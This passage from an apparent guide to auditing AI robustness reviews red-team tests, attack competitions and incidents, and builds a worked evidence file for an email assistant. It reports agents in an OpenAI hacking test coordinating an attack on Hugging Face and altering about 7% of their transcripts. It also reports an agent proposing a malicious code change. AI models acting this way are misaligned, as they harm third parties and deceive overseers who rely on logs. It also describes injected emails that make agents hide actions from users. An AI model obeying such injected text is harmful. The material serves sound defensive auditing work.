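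Random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain a gap that large, since the margin of error on the 44% is only about 2.3 points. The figures under 1% are harder to interpret. They correspond to at most 18 violations, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would report about 18 for a model that never failed. The judge must have done slightly better than that on these models, but even a small error rate could reverse their order. The test also doesn't show how much of the gap between open and closed models comes from the models themselves, because providers of closed models often run filters around them. A company that deploys an open model can add its own filters.

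Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that can write and run programs, scoring whole conversations, and asking security experts to judge what the agent builds. This is more demanding than the method behind these figures, which used 1,849 single-message prompts and a model as the judge. The simpler method can rank models by their willingness to answer, but it can't measure how much damage an attacker could do with one of them in an afternoon.

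Their scoring rules are more useful to an auditor than the headline figures. Graders rate how harmful the request is before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look suspicious. They then rate how much the answer helps by asking what the user would still have to supply. Together, the two ratings determine the finding's severity. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. A company could write similar rules for its email assistant, so that redirecting a payment counts as more serious than leaking a meeting time.

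Scale's customers include leading AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies, so it has commercial reasons to please developers and to persuade everyone else that models need more testing. These incentives don't make the result wrong, but they are a reason to ask for the individual verdicts.

### Reading a scanner's report

Automated scanners produce reports quickly and at little cost. Promptfoo, which makes such a scanner, published *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. According to a summary by Plushcap, the assessment took about 30 minutes. The attack success rate was 4.3% at baseline, 61.0% with a single-turn attack and 78.5% with a multi-turn attack.

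Promptfoo compares its findings with OpenAI's own jailbreak score of 0.878 for one variant of GPT-5.2, which implies that about 12% of answers were unsafe. The two companies used different prompts, attacks and judges, so OpenAI's 12% and Promptfoo's 78.5% don't contradict each other. OpenAI would also benefit from publishing a low figure, and Promptfoo from a high one. The harmful outputs that Promptfoo describes are still good evidence that the model could produce them, but the percentages need much more documentation before anyone can use them.

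An attack success rate can change substantially if a scanner treats empty responses as errors and leaves them out. Reco, a security vendor, found almost identical safety scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%, because Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was refusing. Suppose an email assistant returned nothing for 122 of 200 attacks (61%), and 12 attacks succeeded. The success rate would be 6% of all attacks but 15% of the 78 that got a response.

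The right figure depends on why the response was empty. If a safeguard blocked the attack, the attack failed and should be counted. If the connection timed out, the scanner never tested that goal and should try again. An agent could send data to an attacker and then return no text. Reco excluded such cases by counting a response as a hard block only if it contained no text and the model had not used any tools. A company should also check how many ordinary emails get an empty response.

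Changing the judge's verdicts by hand creates a similar problem. If the company's reviewer looks only at the 12 attempts the judge marked as successes and decides that six did no harm, the rate falls to 3%, but nobody has checked the rest for successes the judge missed.

A researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards and shared examples. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Both objections are legitimate, but Anthropic was judging its own product. To settle such a dispute, an outsider would need a record of which model gave each answer and a definition of harmful help that both sides had accepted beforehand.

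For a scanner's report to serve as audit evidence, the logs should therefore include:

- every attack, with the full response and any tools the system used, whether or not the attack succeeded
- the model that answered, and any filter that stepped in
- the cause of each empty response or error, and whether the scanner tried again
- the judge's original verdict, any later change, and who made the change and why
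- the version of the scanner and of its attack collection

A scanner whose dashboard shows only a single percentage and a green light may still store the detailed results behind them. The auditor should ask for an export of those results before accepting the percentage.

### What is still missing for an audit

Even a detailed card leaves large gaps, because it describes a model and not a customer's product. None of the published tests uses the customer's own mailbox, system prompt or payment tools. Anthropic runs its injection probes in many of its own products, but a company that builds an assistant on the same model may have to add something similar itself. In the Shade test, the probes reduced the number of scenarios in which injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 31 to 18, so a company that wrongly assumes they are present would seriously underestimate its risk.

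Many of the published figures cover a fixed list of attacks, or even one attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls on the models in over 99% of cases. The figure doesn't cover other techniques, and it may not hold for this one if attackers can vary it.

Anthropic reports attempt budgets most clearly, giving results for several numbers of attempts in its cards. An average over all attempts, like OpenAI's 3.77%, doesn't show how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed eventually. Developers publish less about judges. Anthropic's account of the Gray Swan benchmark doesn't explain how Gray Swan decided that an attack had succeeded, or how often that decision was wrong. With only five successes in 7,124 runs, a few missed successes would change the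 rate considerably.

Linking a result to a version is harder than it used to be, because one product name can cover several behaviours. Fable 5.1 routes some requests to Opus 4.8. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as high-risk, which is sensible but could distort a test. If OpenAI flagged a red team's account after its first few hundred attacks, the model would respond more cautiously to later attacks than it would to a new attacker. Testers should record whether the provider has flagged or restricted their account.

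The developers' claims also lack an acceptance criterion, so a deployer can't tell from them what result would have made the developer hold the model back. "Most robust to date" and "significantly more robust" compare a model with earlier ones, and a model that improves on a weak predecessor can still be unsuitable for handling payments. The deployer therefore has to set its own limit before reading the card.

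### Why developers hold back detail

Some of the missing information could help attackers. Full transcripts from the Shade test would contain hundreds of working injections, many of which might succeed against other companies' products. Promptfoo withheld some outputs because it considered them too harmful to publish. Developers also have reason to keep test prompts secret, since a benchmark loses its value if models train on it.

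Safety concerns also limit what outside testers can do. Anthropic now requires external evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, because it wants stricter security as its models become more capable. This limits how many people can access a dangerous model, but it also prevents testers from measuring how well the model resists attacks without the classifiers. An auditor would need that measurement to judge what happens when a classifier fails.

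These are convincing reasons to withhold attack texts, harmful outputs and the detailed workings of filters. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of attempts, the judge's error rates, the confidence intervals and the exact version tested, which would not help an attacker much. Even keeping the defence itself secret helped only a little in Nasr and colleagues' experiment.

Developers could compromise by showing the full evidence to a few trusted reviewers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which mainly covers the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes, has a section on what the company redacts. For an earlier report, in April, Anthropic asked its internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer who sees the full evidence could confirm that a company had not used security as an excuse to hide an unfavourable result.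 Deployers and their auditors would still have to trust the reviewer's opinion, and would learn most if the reviewer could publish disagreements.

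## Independent tests and incidents in deployed systems

Government institutes, non-profit groups and entrants in public competitions also attack AI models to test them, and they have no product launch at stake. CAISI, the NIST centre that drafted the guidance on automated benchmarks, does this testing for the US government. In January 2025 it published an experiment on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against a system that can take actions.

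CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports results from AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office, travel, messaging and banking tasks while reading material that an attacker has planted. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting these attacks. The strongest attack already in the test succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks. They tried these attacks on office tasks they had held back, so that an attack could not score well just because its wording suited the practice tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks, although they had been developed only on office tasks.

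For a group of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. As with Claude Opus 4.5, the slow rise suggests that some cases were much harder than others. The five tasks also differed greatly in severity. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was running a malicious script, which succeeded often and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A third, stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom, rarely succeeded but would do great damage. A risk committee would learn more from five separate rates than from the 57% average.

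CAISI has since built an automated attacker that measures how much effort it takes to exploit a model. According to a March presentation (NIST, 2026), the system uses an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its attacks and keeping the ones that do best. It found strong attacks against leading models, and Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones in its tests.

CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, when NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to hijacking than leading US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests using publicly known jailbreak prompts, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. The testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any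 filters DeepSeek might add to its own service, so part of the gap may come from filters around the closed US models. The comparison is still relevant to a company that plans to download DeepSeek's models and run them without filters.

### Time and cost to a first break

AISI also reports how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and were about equally effective, so their success rates alone would not have shown the difference between the two systems.

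AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the time experts needed to find one showed real, though uneven, progress in some systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer that reports only its time for biological misuse is reporting the result for its best-defended area.

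FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimates how much money an attack takes rather than how many hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and recombined them automatically. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each of four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

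Of the random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average number of combinations an attacker has to try before finding one that works is roughly 1 divided by the share that work:

1 ÷ 0.063 ≈ 16 for Grok 4.5

1 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro

The expected cost of a first success is the expected number of combinations tried multiplied by the price of trying one. FAR.AI estimated this cost at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, after correcting for combinations that largely duplicate each other. Combinations chosen by experts did much better. Of 500, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini.

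No combination was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one, just as a test with no successful attacks gives only an upper limit on the success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the bound at $14,000 for an attacker using FAR.AI's tools and states that this does not certify either model as secure. The test did not include attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

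That omission probably explains why two independent testers reached opposite results on GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably GPT-5.5. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,800. A bound like FAR.AI's $14,000 therefore shouldn't go into a risk file as the price of breaking a model.

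| Measure | What a risk committee can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with a stated attempt budget | The share of the tested goals this attacker would achieve | The work that went into preparing the attacks |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Whether breaking the safeguards takes a beginner's afternoon or a specialist's week | How quickly others could copy the finished attack |
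| Cost to a first universal jailbreak | How cheaply someone with a given toolkit could find an attack | Attacks that the toolkit can't produce |

The most serious limitation of the time and cost measures is that jailbreaks can be copied. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and someone posts it online, the next attacker can use it in a few seconds. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous version worked unchanged on the new model, while another attack took about 150 minutes of an attacker's time. A committee therefore also needs to know how fast the provider can detect and block a new jailbreak.

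The time experts need also depends on who they are. The seven-hour figure comes from one team, and another might need two hours or 20. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff.

The company with the email assistant could use both measures. From the 6% attack success rate, it could estimate how many of a large number of routine malicious emails would get through. To estimate how long a determined fraudster would need, it could pay a specialist to try to redirect one payment and record the hours until the first success. If that took three hours and the company reviewed its logs once a week, the review would probably come too late.

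All of these measures require a real attack. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when testers asked directly and up to 99.4% when they added one short jailbreak. A deployer that tested only direct requests would have missed this vulnerability.

### Public attack competitions

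Competitions bring in far more attackers than any institute employs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, the security company behind the benchmark in Anthropic's system card. The contest drew 464 people, who competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios that covered office tools, coding and computer use. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

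In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of the attack. In one, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack, the agent followed these instructions and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary. A program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model scored its final answer.

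The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for a verdict only if they thought the attack had worked. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. An attack that worked without its author noticing would count as a failed attempt.

The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't concentrate on a famous brand, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. A few skilled participants still strongly influenced the results. Successes rose in proportion to attempts until the end, which suggests that participants weren't running out of attacks and that a longer contest would have found more.

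Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given what participants knew, but a criminal who could steal a large payment may be more skilled and patient than someone competing for part of $40,000.

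CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which had worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company considering a weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on stronger ones, because attackers can reuse them too.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Several developers, including Reflection, are also sponsoring a three-week challenge with larger prizes that targets agents as companies deploy them.

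### When the developer's figure is the higher one

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often in outside testing than in the developer's own. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% in the public contest and 4.7% in Anthropic's tests.

Opus 4.5's two figures most likely differ because the tests used different attacks. The contest counted every attempt, including beginners' first tries, and usually required the attacker to hide the attack from the user. Benchmarks tend to keep only attacks that have already worked. Gray Swan built one from this contest by taking up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all. Replaying such a collection would produce a much higher attack success rate than the contest did, even against the same models. Neither figure is wrong, but a buyer who compared the contest's 0.5% with another developer's benchmark result would be comparing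 two kinds of test.

Judging rules can produce similar differences. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful goals for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The institute counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This rule removes many false alarms but does not recover successes that an earlier check missed.

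### Who pays, who approves and who may talk

An outside tester can still depend on the company it tests. AI developers helped to sponsor Gray Swan's contest, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on it. Anthropic's model had the best result, and the worst was from Google, which has no employees among the authors. The contest hid the models' names and used automated judging, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation, but readers of the ranking should know who took part.

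AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers for money. AISI has £360 million in government funding and CAISI has about $10 million for 2026, according to the New York Times article reprinted by News Times. Both still need developers' cooperation to see a model before release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end it. CAISI's agreements with developers give it privileged access before and after release and waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid jailbreaking. They also provide for sharing results confidentially, so the public may never see the most useful ones.

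METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed the terms of one of its investigations in unusual detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike EchoLeak, this incident did not involve injected instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

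METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Close contact also improved the evidence, because after METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of records.

Communication between OpenAI's staff and METR became part of a public dispute in October, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's inquiry.

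OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave, orally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared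 OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute still shows that outside testing is vulnerable to unclear rules about sharing information. An evaluator relies on employees to explain how a dataset was built or which logs are missing, and employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably share less. An agreement with an evaluator should therefore name the people who may talk to it, the material they may hand over and the person who decides doubtful cases. A risk committee that receives an outside report can ask to see those terms, and can ask who paid for the evaluation and who could remove text from the report.

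### Three attacks through email

Attacks on deployed products provide a check on this testing. Tests of the model alone would have given little warning of EchoLeak. A high injection rate would have shown that the model needed the protective layers Microsoft had put around it, but only an attack on the whole product could show that those layers failed together. The general danger was already known. In its January 2025 study, CAISI had often got an agent to follow instructions to send a user's files to a stranger.

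Researchers could describe EchoLeak step by step because they had carried out the attack themselves. Finding out whether a criminal had done the same would require logs from Microsoft or its customers. For each question, the logs would need to record which emails the assistant retrieved, the text it received and any outside address that its answer caused the user's software to contact. A finding of "no evidence of exploitation" is much more informative if such logs exist and cover the whole period before the fix.

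In December 2026, researchers reported three ReLeak routes that resending the EchoLeak email after Microsoft's fix would not have revealed. An adaptive test of the repaired product would have been more likely to find them. The researchers know of no affected customers, but they can't see customers' logs, and an employee who hasn't opened the email has nothing suspicious to report.

A test that covered only data leaks would have missed the fake payment task in Barracuda's invoice case, because no data leaves the company. The contest scenario with the hidden contract deadline is much closer to that case, because in both the assistant takes an action that looks like normal office work. The email shows what the attacker wanted. To find out what happened next, an investigator would need a record linking the task to the email that caused it, along with the approval and payment records.

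Logs can also be incomplete or false. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. Some of the agents' messages were missing from the data. A company whose assistant can run commands should keep its logs on a system the assistant can't change.

In 2026, an agent that AISI was testing proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The incident was not a prompt injection. AISI stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. It had to rely on its own records to investigate, searching the transcripts with software and having experts read them. It identified 19 cases in 10 of 122 runs. AISI could report the total number of runs because it had started and recorded all of them. Public reports about commercial products almost never include an equivalent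 figure.

### What incident counts leave out

The number of incidents on record depends on four quantities, and a published count gives only their product:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts against one assistant and succeed 5% of the time, victims notice one success in five, and they report one in ten of those:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 recorded incident

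A second assistant that faces 100,000 attempts and gives way to only 0.05% of them would also have one recorded incident, although it is 100 times as resistant. If the first company improved its monitoring until it noticed every successful attack, its count would rise from one to five, even though the attacks and the assistant had not changed. A buyer who chose the product with the fewest recorded incidents could therefore choose the one with the weakest monitoring.

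The last two shares are probably small. Attackers in Gray Swan's contest repeatedly got agents to do harm while giving the user a harmless-looking answer, so a victim may never know about the attack. Companies may prefer to settle a fraud quietly. Outside researchers also hold back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that people who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in better reporting channels.

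Well-documented incidents are still useful for testing. The company with the email assistant could add each new case to its list of attack goals and test it in several new wordings. It could also count attempts to estimate how often attacks succeed. If its filter stopped 4,000 malicious emails in a quarter and staff later found three that had changed a task or leaked data, the rough success rate among known attacks would be 3 in 4,003. That rate would leave out any attacks that both the filter and the staff missed.

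## What auditors say they need, and a worked evidence file

A company may have its own test results, a developer's system card and a record of incidents, but no file that lets someone else check its conclusion. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what such a check should cover. They screened 2,890 research records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for auditing robustness. Their definition of robustness includes coping with accidental problems, such as noisy data, as well as resisting attack. In July and August 2026, practitioners rated each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Across the 128 usable responses, 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were 4 or 5.

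### What the requirements cover

Under these requirements, an auditor first defines the claim, including which system, attacks and conditions of use it covers, and what it leaves out and why. The organisation states in writing which data, code, logs and internal results the auditor may inspect. If the organisation withholds something, the auditor must explain how this narrows the conclusion.

The evidence should include logs that would let an investigator reconstruct a failure, and a record of where the test data came from. The auditor should report unresolved problems alongside the findings. If a lack of time or money kept the test small, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what the test covered. The auditor should reassess the conclusion at planned intervals and after important changes, such as a new model or a newly discovered attack. One respondent warned against reassessing after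 every minor change.

Owotogbe and colleagues called a requirement strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of its ratings were a 4 or a 5. Of the 43 requirements, 41 met this standard. The other two fell short on agreement. Involving stakeholders according to their exposure to failures, their knowledge and their authority received 71.9%, and making a model more robust through changes to its training received 73.4%. The wording of the training requirement may explain its score. The summary in the survey results says audits should "apply" such changes, which would leave auditors judging their own work. One respondent objected to mixing auditing with engineering, and in the final version auditors only assess whether the changes worked.

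Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover components from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. It requires auditors to identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, assess how a change or failure in them could affect it, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. For an assistant built on another company's model, this may be one of the most important requirements, although nobody has rated it.

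The survey is weak evidence of what experienced auditors want. The researchers sent 1,720 invitations through GitHub and LinkedIn and received 143 replies (8.3%). Only a third of the respondents they kept had audited or assessed AI robustness, 40% had less than a year's experience of such work, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Respondents could also endorse good logs, trained staff and clear reports without having to choose between them, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a company with a small budget could leave out.

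No one has yet tried the list in real audits either. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors use the list to assess the same system, then comparing their conclusions with those of auditors who work without it. Until someone does this, auditors can use the list to find gaps in an audit plan but can't cite it as proof that the plan works.

### Security concerns in compliance frameworks

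A company could instead build its file around an existing compliance framework. Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, warn that this can create a "false sense of security". They examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, an AI toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently read each document line by line, looking for advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They scored each concern for likelihood and severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, and the researchers removed any of these that fewer than three experts accepted.

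The team found 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's framework, 30 in the toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Many come from vague wording. For example, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two companies could both claim to stay within them while tolerating very different attack success rates.

The headline percentages are less reliable. The paper reports that NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, but "unaddressed" only means that the researchers rated the concern high or extremely high. The paper counts 49 such concerns out of 78, which is 63%, and elsewhere gives the figure as 56%. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

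Madhavan and colleagues did not compare organisations that follow the frameworks with organisations that don't, so they can't show that the gaps lead to successful attacks. They also acknowledge that the toolkit and ALTAI have other main purposes, such as protecting people's rights. Their examples do support the more modest conclusion that a company adopting one of these frameworks still has to supply its own definitions, limits and tests.

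### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's conclusion also depends on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | Whether particular attacks worked on this system |
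| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Whether attacks guided by that information work |
| White-box | Examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it | Whether much stronger attacks work, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, data and internal test results | Whether the organisation's account of its tests is complete and consistent |

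Black-box testers, like all attack testers, can find failures but can't rule them out. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, so if an injection fails, they may not know whether the model resisted it or a filter caught it. This matters if the company later replaces the filter.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, which makes the search for attacks much more efficient. Some attacks found this way look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. An auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether dangerous behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such retraining removed a model's safety training almost entirely. These methods are better at revealing the worst a model can do, but they can't guarantee that no attack remains.

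*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Someone who had read all the code and documents would know how an assistant was supposed to behave, but would still have to send it test emails to see what it did. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that limits on outsiders' queries may leave them with too few results for a sound statistical conclusion.

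A company that rents its model from a provider can rarely offer an auditor white-box access. For an email assistant, black-box access to the whole product and outside-the-box access to the company's records are a good practical combination. The auditor can then attack the product directly and check that the company has disclosed every round of its own tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for developers of the most capable models. At the first, auditors test one system for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements on trust, so they can find obvious failures but not deliberate concealment. At the second, they spend months reproducing some of the company's tests and interviewing staff, which can expose cherry-picked results. The third involves years of continuous access, and the fourth is meant to detect active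 deception. The paper very roughly estimates that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible as of January 2026.

Few companies would spend that much on auditing an email assistant. But even in a small audit, the auditor can state which of the company's assertions nobody checked.

### The file, up to the first attack

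Suppose the company with the email assistant has fixed the weaknesses behind its 12 successful attacks and wants to give all its staff a new version. The evidence file has eleven parts, and the company completes the first five before anyone sends an attack.

The first part is the **claim**: "An outsider who sends up to ten malicious emails per goal achieves fewer than 1% of the goals on our list against version 3.2, configured as our staff use it." The list has 5,000 goals, and the company has removed near-duplicates from it. Half of the goals are to make the assistant propose a false payment change, and half are to extract confidential data.

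Under **system version**, the company records the exact model, system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and settings. It also stores a digital fingerprint of every file it controls, so an auditor can confirm the tested version is the one in use. It can't fingerprint the provider's model, so it notes that the provider could change the model or route some requests to another one without the company knowing.

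The **threat model** is an outsider who knows which product the company uses and can rewrite an email after each failure, but has no password and no help from an employee. The company has tested only English emails. It has not tested calendar invitations and has switched off the assistant's access to them.

The **acceptance criterion** needs a justification, because 1% is only a round number until someone connects it to a loss the company can bear. The company expects 50 attempts a year to redirect a payment and 20 to steal data. Each of these is a campaign of up to ten emails in pursuit of one goal. With the figures assumed earlier for wrong approvals (one in ten) and the cost of a fraud ($80,000), a successful payment attack costs $8,000 on average. A successful data theft costs $50,000. If every campaign succeeded, the yearly loss would be:

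50 × $8,000 + 20 × $50,000 = $1,400,000

The risk committee will accept an expected loss of $14,000 a year, which gives the highest tolerable success rate:

$14,000 ÷ $1,400,000 = 0.01, or 1%

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also starts by turning a verbal risk level into a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. This lets an auditor challenge each input. An auditor who thinks a data theft would cost $100,000, for example, can work out that the limit should be nearer 0.6%. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors define criteria themselves, instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen.

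The company decides to count the claim as supported only if the 95% upper limit on the success rate, and not just the measured rate, is below 1%.

In the **test plan**, the testers draw 200 goals at random from each half of the list. An automated attacker gets ten attempts at each goal and receives the reason for each failed attempt, which is more information than a real outsider would have. The testers reset the attacker after every goal to keep the results independent. This makes it weaker in one respect than a criminal, who would carry over lessons from one goal to the next. The company therefore also pays a specialist to spend three days trying to redirect one payment, and will report the outcome separately as a single campaign.

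The plan is flawed because, with 400 goals, the assistant can meet the criterion only if no attack succeeds. Even one success would give an upper limit of 1.2%. If the true attack success rate were 0.5%, well within the allowed limit, the assistant would have only a 13% chance of passing. The company could have found this flaw with a short calculation.

### Logs, judge and result

For every attempt, the **logs** contain the malicious email, the full text that reached the model, the assistant's answer, every tool it used and any errors. The company keeps the logs on a system that the assistant can't change. It also restricts who can read them, because they may contain working attacks.

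The judge is a program that searches the logs for a false payment proposal or for marked confidential data on its way to an outside address. For the **judge check**, two people review all of the almost 4,000 attempts, which takes each of them about 67 hours at a minute per attempt. The company considered having people review only 100 of the goals that the program counts as failures, but decided that this sample would be too small. If the program counted 398 failures and the reviewers found no mistakes in their sample, the program could still plausibly have missed successes on up to 10 other goals, which is far too many for a limit of 1%.

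The **result** is two successes in 400 goals, or 0.5%. Both attacks stole data through a link in the assistant's answer, and the reviewers found no other successes. The specialist failed to redirect the payment.

The measured rate is half the limit, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.6%, so the company has not shown whether its claim is true or false. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would allow two or fewer successful attacks about 24% of the time, so the result can't rule out a system that just misses the requirement.

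### From a success rate to a yearly loss

To describe the **residual risk**, the company must combine the success rate with how often attackers try and how much harm they do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) multiplies the probability of a successful attack by its impact, then weights each type of attack by its frequency or by attackers' presumed motivation. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores the severity of each attack goal separately from the ease of achieving it, so a company can revise its view of how harmful a leak would be and update the risk without changing the test results.

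| Goal | Achieved | Campaigns a year | Loss per success | Expected loss at the measured rate | Expected loss at the 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
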